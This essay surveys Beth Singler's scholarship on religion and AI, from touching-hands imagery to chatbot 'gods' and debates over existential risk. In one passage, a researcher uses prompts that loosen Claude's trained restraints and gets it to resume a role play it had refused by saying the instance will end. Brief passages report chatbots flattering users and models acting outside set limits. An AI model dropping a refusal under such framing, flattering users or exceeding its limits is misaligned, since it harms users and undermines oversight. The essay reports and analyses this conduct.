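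She collected 79 examples, 76 of them from Google image searches for "artificial intelligence" and "artificial intelligence touching". The other three were the Commission's picture, a scene from the television series *Star Trek: Picard* and an image from the website of the conspiracy theorist David Icke. The second search term was bound to find touching hands, so the collection shows how the pictures vary but not what share of AI images they make up. The pictures were certainly widespread. Thirty-eight came from stock image sites, and when Singler searched for copies of these, she found hundreds, if not thousands, of websites using them. Many of the sites she recorded dealt with business or technology, and one seller on Amazon offered the design on blackout curtains.

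Most of the pictures had a blue colour scheme, which marketers associate with intelligence and trust. All the human hands looked white and male, except in one photograph of a white woman, which appeared twice. Singler asks whom such pictures favour when they use one kind of person to represent humanity. Many of the pictures also had a spark between the fingers, which the fresco lacks. She connects the spark with *Frankenstein* and with Luigi Galvani's eighteenth-century experiments, in which electricity made dead frogs' muscles twitch.

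In the fresco, Adam is on the left and God on the right. The AI hand was in Adam's place in 53 of the pictures (67 per cent), and the human hand in God's. Singler suggests that these images raise humanity to God's position as creator, and may hint at a future in which AI succeeds its maker. In the other 26 pictures, the AI hand was on God's side. She concluded that the designers had probably arranged the hands for visual reasons, though she found it tempting to read these pictures as showing AI creating humans.

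If so, the more common arrangement may not mean much either. Singler did not ask designers why they chose it or viewers what they saw in it. She argues that the touching fingers bring creation to mind even on a business website. That is likely for people who recognise the fresco, but an editor may have picked the image just because it was a familiar way to illustrate an article about AI. The pictures also complicate the idea that people see AI as a god, because most of them put AI in the place of Adam, who depends on someone else for life.

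### The 2023 exchange in *Debates do NER*

In 2023 the Brazilian journal *Debates do NER* published a Portuguese translation of the Twitter article, along with comments from four scholars and a reply from Singler. The scholars admired her work, but several of their questions were essentially about when a religious metaphor counts as religion.

In *Comentário de Kołodziejska a Singler* (2023), Marta Kołodziejska, a sociologist at the University of Warsaw, noted that people who find bargains in second-hand shops tweet that the "thrift gods" have blessed them. Nearly all of them are joking, and no mysterious technology is involved, so she asked what made the algorithm tweets different. She also thought that Singler had said too little about irony, about how she had designed her categories and about the conversations the tweets came from.

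Giulia Evolvi, of Erasmus University Rotterdam, approved of Singler's decision to study what people say without first defining religion. But Evolvi (2023), in *Comment by Evolvi to Singler*, asked how a researcher could then identify such talk as religious. She also asked whether the tweets might lead to a new religious movement or simply continued traditional religious imagery.

*AI Gods, Jeans Gods, and Thrift Gods* (Singler, 2023) opens with a similar objection from a master's student, who pointed out that nobody concludes jeans are a god when someone on a night out says they are "really blessing you". Singler answers that such metaphors work because people already know what the thing is like. Calling a kind person an angel refers to their kindness, and nobody takes it to mean they have wings. People also know that jeans affect how someone looks, but AI has no such settled attributes,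 because the word can refer to a machine, a field of research, a future being or a human aspiration. She calls AI "liminal", meaning between familiar categories, as ghosts and zombies are, and thinks this invites religious language.

This is a good answer for talk about superintelligence, whose nature is unknown. It works less well for the tweets, because the people who wrote about YouTube knew which attribute they meant, its power over which videos get seen.

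Singler answers that people have long seen luck as a divine gift, so the tweets about thrift gods also show religious language living on. This supports the religious reading but weakens the claim that the phrase reveals something about AI. If bargain hunters and video makers talk the same way, the tweets may mainly show how people talk about luck. Singler took the plural in "algorithm gods" as a sign that technology was encouraging polytheism, but the comparison suggests that people may just have adapted an existing joke.

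In reply to Evolvi, Singler proposed a "theory of religious mind". She argued that researchers should assume that people have their own idea of religion and act on it, even if no definition captures it. Applying this requires knowing what people think they are doing, but Singler reports no interviews with the people who wrote the tweets. Under her theory, the user who called the phrase "non religious" would not seem to be using it religiously. On whether the tweets were a new movement or an old tradition, Singler answered, "Why not both". She agreed with Kołodziejska that the article's description of her method was a weakness, but said that some of the tweets had no further context to report.

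Carly Machado, an anthropologist at the Federal Rural University of Rio de Janeiro, gave an example of language that probably is religious. Machado (2023), in *A New Updating of Religion?*, recalled hearing from labour researchers about evangelical app workers on the outskirts of Brazilian cities who called the app a "blessing" that "fell from the sky" when they were short of work. Presumably they would thank God for this gift, so even sincere religious language about an algorithm need not treat the algorithm as a god.

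#### Priests, magicians and the people responsible

In a footnote, Singler wondered whether people who sell advice on how to succeed on YouTube might be the algorithm's prophets or priests. Jacob Boss of Indiana University, in *Reaching Through the Cloud* (2023), thought they were closer to magicians as the sociologist Émile Durkheim described them. Durkheim's priest binds people into a moral community, whereas his magician "has a clientele, not a Church". The advice sellers' clients are separate individuals competing for attention.

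Durkheim also traced religion to "collective effervescence", the excitement people share and draw new strength from when they gather around something sacred. Boss found nothing like it in the tweets, where the blessings were extra views, pleasing songs and good fares.

Singler replied that scholars and religious authorities have often used the distinction between magic and religion to belittle magic. She added that priests also make offerings in the hope of results, and doubted that algorithm experts try to control the system. They may only want to be noticed, like people who add keywords to a CV. These points weaken the contrast between priest and magician, but they do not show that a community exists. Singler partly concedes this by saying that her fieldwork with deliberately founded AI religions shows clearer signs of ritual and community than the tweets do.

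Boss also made a political argument, that talk of an AI god lets developers keep "ducking behind the curtain" while their systems harm people. He compared platform workers with the lesser gods in the Babylonian myth of Atrahasis, who burn their tools and surround the house of their overseer, Ellil, though platform workers have trouble finding their overseer. Singler shared his concern but warned that another myth might add to the confusion. She had raised much the same concern that August in Marketplace's *For many, AI is a religious experience* (2023), where she said that seeing AI as a god can hide the people who decide what an algorithm should optimise.

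Neither of them tested whether people who talk this way forget the companies involved, and some of the tweets suggest they do not. One user sarcastically looked forward to YouTube hiding every video "not blessed by the algorithm", and the user who tweeted about Trident blamed money. Kołodziejska made a similar point when she called AI a peculiar deity because people know that humans made it, which may make its curses especially frustrating.

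#### Will the mystery fade?

Machado questioned the article's focus on Christianity and asked whether any AI is free of entanglement with religion. Singler pointed to forthcoming work on other traditions, but said that people who put "the Algorithm" in God's place mostly imagine a single god, shaped by a common form of Christianity. She answered the question about entanglement with a "loud and perhaps obvious" no, and added that religion cannot exist without technology either, since it needs things like buildings, clothing and books. But if every technology is entangled with religion, another example reveals little about AI in particular, and it is hard to see what could count against the claim.

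Kołodziejska asked whether religious talk about AI might fade as similar talk about the internet had. In the 1990s enthusiasts described the internet in utopian and religious terms, but this became less popular once the internet was an ordinary part of life. Singler doubted that most people understand how the internet works even now. She also pointed out that the internet has remained mainly a place, whereas companies deliberately present AI as an individual people can talk to. This is her best argument for treating AI as a special case, though it applies better to chatbots than to the ranking systems in the tweets she studied. She admitted that it would be hard to measure any change in the use of the phrase she studied, because some of the newer tweets containing it were her own.

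## Chatbots, new gods and the dispute over AI risk, 2023 to 2026

Singler's textbook, *Religion and Artificial Intelligence: An Introduction*, came out in 2024, when the public already knew chatbots such as ChatGPT. She argues across twenty case studies that religion and AI are entangled, among people who reject religion as well as believers.

The first half of the book sorts religious communities' responses to AI into rejection, adoption and adaptation. Singler and Eiviler (2025) explain in *Insights from Current Research on the Entanglements of AI and Religion* that rejection ranges from minor criticism to complete exclusion. Adoption is a deliberate choice to use AI, for example to write a sermon. Adaptation happens in the background, as when the Covid-19 pandemic pushed worship online. The second half covers transhumanism, new religious movements devoted to AI, and posthumanism, the idea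 that something else will or should replace humans.

One case is Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics. According to Lemasters (2024), in *Beth Singler, Religion and Artificial Intelligence*, Singler looked at the Saudi government's political and financial motives and at online forums, where people asked what the gesture meant in a country that limited women's rights. Some Muslims object to humanlike machines, but she points out that AI already plays a part in the Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, so it is wrong to say that Islam forbids AI. AI and Faith's *Review and Response for Religion and Artificial Intelligence by Dr. Beth Singler* picks out another case, the use of mechanical elephants in Hindu temple rituals that once required live ones.

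Audiences most often ask Singler which religion is most likely to accept or reject AI. These cases explain why she dislikes the question. She told Brickell, in *Why AI Can't Escape Religion*, that it treats each religion as a monolith.

The book won a 2025 prize from the International Society for Science and Religion. Lemasters, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, praised its clear structure, its discussion questions and its attention to religions other than Christianity. He thought it gave too little attention to what exists and what people ought to do. For example, it does not address whether religions should adopt new technologies, an omission he considered forgivable in an introduction. The AI and Faith reviewer, a Christian, considered some of the discussion questions and worried more about technology leaders who already ask the public for faith than about a future machine that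 preaches.

The gap that Lemasters noticed follows from Singler's practice of bracketing, which she also calls methodological agnosticism. In 2023 she joined the public argument about whether AI endangers humanity, where that neutrality is harder to keep.

### Two conversations with Claude

*Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) examines how a chatbot comes to talk like a mystic. In March 2024 Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, held two conversations with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, the first of 43,000 words and the second of 14,000. Singler then helped analyse the transcripts much as she would an interview with a New Age believer.

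Shanahan opened both conversations with prompts that loosened the restraints Anthropic had trained into Claude. He invited it to speak in confidence in the first and had it play a fictional computer with godlike powers in the second. He then suggested themes, urged it to be more adventurous and pressed it to go deeper.

The first conversation was fairly sober. Claude wrote that it did not know whether it was conscious, and answered Shanahan's objections with a coherent account of what a bodiless self might be like. The second was ecstatic. Shanahan asked for Maitreya, the Buddha whom Buddhists expect in a future age, and Claude called itself "the Maitreya-Claude, bodhisattva of the digital aeon". Its replies mixed Hindu goddesses, Gnosticism and *Alice in Wonderland* with Moravec's "Mind Fire", a term Shanahan had supplied. They contained no specifically Islamic terms and misquoted a Buddhist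 mantra and a ritual by the occultist Aleister Crowley.

When the role play turned to self-annihilation, Claude refused to continue because the theme might be psychologically harmful. It resumed after Shanahan replied that this instance of Claude would cease to exist when the conversation ended, so the role play could have no consequences.

Shanahan and Singler explain all this without attributing beliefs to the model. A large language model calculates how likely each possible next word is, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. In a chatbot, the text is the whole conversation so far, set out like a play script. Shanahan and Singler therefore describe the model as playing a character, whose part develops as the user responds. They see little reason to take its statements about its own consciousness at face value, but they also doubt that it merely repeats its training data.

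Some facts about how Claude worked support them. Claude did no computing between turns, so if it had written "I often think about human history", the words could not have referred to a continuous process like a person's thinking. It also carried nothing over from one conversation to another. These facts describe a commercial model of early 2024, and according to the paper, newer systems had already begun to differ.

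Shanahan deliberately led Claude in the conversations, which an ethnographer tries not to do with an informant. He introduced every imaginary object, down to a cup of tea. The paper acknowledges that only a systematic study could establish how the prompts shaped the replies. The transcripts show that this model could produce fluent religious language when a skilled user asked for it, but not how often it would do so for anyone else.

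Much of the paper concerns the online community that devised such prompts. Some of its members believe in "hyperstitions", fictions that help to make themselves real. The term comes from the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group at Warwick University in the 1990s. This could plausibly happen with AI, because models learn from text that includes stories about AI and can play the characters in them. Publishing stories about kind machines may therefore make later models a little kinder, and frightening stories might do the opposite.

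The paper's example of hyperstition is less persuasive. Terminal of Truths, a chatbot trained on conversations between copies of Claude Opus, began to promote an obscene mock religion on Twitter. An anonymous user created a cryptocurrency to go with it, and in just over a week the coin had a market value of over $500 million. But buyers could have hoped to profit without believing in the prophecy, as in any speculative craze.

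### Gods in the chat window

Many people find something sacred in a chatbot without special prompts. In *Identities, AI, Religion and Hope*, a July 2025 talk, Singler said that every week she receives examples of "spiritual artificial consciousnesses" that people believe they have met. She suggested that this happens because chatbots tend to flatter and agree with their users, and because people take fluent language as a sign of intelligence. She also mentioned the Barnum effect, the tendency to hear a general statement as a personal message, which helps to explain the appeal of horoscopes.

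The talk describes different ways AI can become a god. Advertisers present it as all-powerful, and Singler counts the resulting awe as implicit religion. Some people build explicit beliefs around a future superintelligence. Others believe the god is already here and that they can uncover it through conversation.

Singler's main example of a god already present is Leilan. In 2023 Matthew Watkins, who calls himself an explorer of language models, and Jessica Rumbelow, the head of an AI company, found that a few unusual words in a prompt produced uncanny replies. Images generated from two of these words seemed to show a dark "troll god" and a goddess of light, Leilan. Watkins knew that the word behind the troll god might come from text about a cryptocurrency expert in the training data, but he still thought something transcendent was happening. He coined "LLM theism". A small community now circulates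 Leilan's "transmissions" and commentary by AI-generated priestesses and professors.

Singler sent an anonymised essay by one of these invented professors to theologians she knew at Cambridge. One called it "too breathless" and wondered whether AI had helped to write it. Specialists could see through the essay, but she fears that other readers will be fooled because it sounds authoritative and cites real scholars. A Catholic chatbot called Father Justin was more obviously unreliable when it recommended baptising babies in Gatorade.

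Singler doubts that these gods are as new as their followers believe. She told Brickell that they "fall into existing templates and types of theism", partly because generative AI reassembles older material. In Farsight's *Deus in Machina*, an interview from March 2026, she said that comparisons between AI and God usually depend on a narrow, largely Protestant picture of an all-knowing, all-powerful being. An advanced machine can fit that picture fairly easily, but it would be harder to match to a goddess such as Durga, whose character is much more specific.

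She also discussed Anthony Levandowski, the engineer who founded a church called Way of the Future. In 2017 he suggested that an AI that does everything a god can do is in effect a god, an idea Singler likened to a Turing test for divinity. She doesn't side with either believers, who would find this ridiculous, or people who think humans have always invented their gods, who might see nothing unusual in it.

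Her evidence comes from correspondents who chose to write to her and from small groups that attracted her attention, so it cannot show how common such beliefs are. The Berkman Klein Center's *Sacred and/or Synthetic* (2026) cites an OpenAI figure of more than 70 million requests about religion each week, but that total presumably includes homework questions and requests for Bible verses as well as prayers.

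Reporting by the journalist Sam Kestenbaum suggests that some users regard the chatbot as a way to reach spirits, not as a god. Keen (2026) recounts in *An AI Communion of Saints* that Kestenbaum met Americans who use ChatGPT to contact spirits with names such as Nova and Verya. They think the spirits were always there and that a chatbot gives access to them just as a Ouija board does, without itself being alive. One man in Mississippi said he had been hearing from Verya for years before ChatGPT existed. These beliefs fit Singler's comparison with Spiritualism, the nineteenth-century movement that grew up alongside the telegraph, better than they fit the idea of a machine god.

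Shanahan and Singler point out that the comparison has limits. Unlike the telegraph, which only carried messages, a chatbot composes replies. Spiritualists also needed a medium, while anyone with access to a chatbot can use it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Zurich profile, Singler told Ritter that no earlier technology had taken the form of a "designed personality".

Companies design religious apps and can change or withdraw them. In her 2026 column on these apps, which the University of Zurich introduces in *Religious apps and AI*, Singler asks, "What use is a god in your pocket if he no longer answers?" A believer who depends on a commercial service for guidance could lose it through a software update. The textbook raises related problems, including prayer apps that misuse personal data and the possibility that a company such as Meta will one day own people's digital afterlives.

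Singler is more sceptical of press reports about people who lose loved ones to "AI-fueled spiritual fantasies". In her 2025 talk she asked whether the concern would have become so public if the fantasies had not been spiritual, and whether it continued an older fear of "cults". That may explain some of the coverage, but a chatbot that encourages a delusion can do damage whether or not the delusion is spiritual. In their paper, Singler and Shanahan also acknowledge reports of harm to people who came to depend on AI companions or fell in love with them.

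### Between the Doomers and the Boomers

In the same talk Singler placed herself on a scale from existential despair to existential hope. The "Doomers" at one end fear that AI will destroy humanity, and the "Boomers" at the other want to develop it as fast as possible. She said that her position depends on the issue. She objects to AI's environmental harm, its reliance on workers in poorer countries, and language models built on authors' work without their consent. She came closest to the Doomers when she considered AI-generated text crowding out human research, and she compared the text to bindweed in a garden.

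Singler addressed extinction directly in an essay for *Thinking Tools on AI, Religion & Culture*, which Campbell and Cheong edited in 2023. On 30 May that year, the Center for AI Safety had published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among the signatories. Singler called the sentence "full of apocalyptic portents". She described existential risk as a story about a "god-to-come" that only certain people can placate. She said these people want regulation that they guide and that leaves contemporary capitalism intact.

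Singler also compared two camps of AI critics to factions within a religion. The "AI Ethics" camp studies present harms such as biased algorithms and lost jobs, and she likened its members to believers who work in the here and now. She likened the "AI Risk" camp to believers who await the tribulation or the arrival of a god.

Singler wrote *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) with Fraser Watts, her co-editor on *The Cambridge Companion to Religion and AI*. They call AI a millenarian project, one that promises a coming transformation of the world. Millenarian groups have flourished in times of social stress by promising rescue from outside. Singler and Watts write that AI's ultimate goal, a machine equal to the human mind, "always seems to be in the future". They answer "Probably neither" to the question of whether AI will save or destroy us.

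The comparison is apt in that the arrival of the promised machine keeps being postponed. Unlike the Second Coming, however, AI has produced partial results that anyone can check against earlier forecasts.

In August 2025, Singler gave a talk on how the new AI deities relate to stories about existential risk, according to her curriculum vitae (Singler, 2026). Her latest public discussion, a video on "The Challenges of AI" with three other scholars, appeared in November 2026. In a post introducing the video, she said she was turning her part into a text for publication.

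### Does a religious ancestry make a forecast false?

Singler describes existential risk as a recent version of older apocalyptic stories, with some of the same flaws, but she rarely says outright that the forecasts are false. *The credibility of apocalyptic claims*, an undergraduate's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that predictions of an AI apocalypse resemble Christian ones, which the student considers untrustworthy, while warnings about climate change do not. The student concludes that effective altruists should put climate change first, but accepts that AI is still a risk.

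There is a reasonable case for some suspicion of apocalyptic AI forecasts. People have predicted the end of the world many times and been wrong. If a familiar story can persuade people without much evidence, its popularity is little reason to believe it. The story may also include undefended assumptions, such as a single all-powerful machine or a sudden final crisis. Noema's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* calls the general likeness to apocalyptic thought trite, but identifies a more specific inherited belief, that intelligence must get rid of humankind as it perfects itself. A forecast that relies on this belief needs an argument for it.

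But an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Nuclear missiles are real, even though people describe nuclear war as Armageddon. Randall Reed suggested that a superintelligent AI might acquire godlike power. If it did, people would describe it in religious terms because those terms fitted. Such scenarios may be products of an apocalyptic culture, as Singler replied to him in 2020, but they could still be accurate.

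The main argument for the risk also does not require a god. As Shanahan and Singler summarise it, a powerful AI whose aims do not match human values might destroy humanity as a side effect of pursuing those aims. It would not have to be conscious, hostile or interested in worship. Singler misses this in her 2023 essay when she defines existential risk as the danger from "fully sentient" AI. Her suspicion about motives may fit company heads who want to shape regulation, but it does not fit everyone who warns of the risk. The introduction to the same collection describes how Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left his job at Google and warned of an existential risk.

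Invented numbers can illustrate how much the likeness could count as evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real. Suppose also that there is a 90 per cent chance people would talk about it in apocalyptic terms if it were not real, but only a 60 per cent chance if it were, because sober evidence would produce soberer language. Hearing apocalyptic talk should then lower the estimate from 10 per cent to about 7. If the chance of such talk were 90 per cent in either case, the estimate should not change.

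Singler's own findings support the second assumption. She has argued for years that even atheists use religious images when they talk about AI. Such images become less useful for telling true forecasts from false ones as more people use them.

Supporters of the comparison can answer that the likeness goes beyond language. A Religion News Service article notes that both kinds of prophecy are conditional. In religious prophecies, some people will be spared if they repent, and in AI prophecies, if developers align AI with human values. This makes a prophecy hard to refute, because believers can take credit when the disaster doesn't happen. Warnings about dams and diseases are also conditional, but engineers and doctors can test them by examining the dam or the patient.

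The theologian Christoph Heilig raises a different objection in LMU's *The discourse around AI has quasi-religious overtones*. He argues that if mere possibilities are to govern decisions that affect billions of people, the possible existence of God should count too. This objection is strong against anyone who multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss, as in Pascal's wager, but weaker against people who give technical reasons for thinking the probability is substantial.

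By 2026 some of those reasons came from observation. Developers and outside testers had recorded deployed and experimental models acting against their instructions or outside the limits set for them. Such behaviour is evidence of a kind the older prophecies lacked, though it does not prove that a catastrophe is coming.

Singler's most practical warning is about distraction from the harm AI does now. She fears that talk of extinction will draw attention away from it, much as the Millerites, nineteenth-century American Christians, neglected their farms because they expected Jesus to return. The Millerites' neglect looks foolish because Jesus did not come. Whether work on extinction is a similar waste depends on how likely extinction is, which we can't learn from the comparison. A society also doesn't have to choose between the two concerns the way a farmer chose between harvesting and waiting,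 because laws that make companies test their systems could help with both.

Hyperstition, in which a story helps bring about what it describes, makes it harder to separate a story from its truth. If models learn how to behave partly from what people write about AI, then stories about a vengeful machine god could make a dangerous machine slightly more likely. The stories' religious origins would then be part of the cause of the danger, and a reason to study the stories rather than dismiss them.
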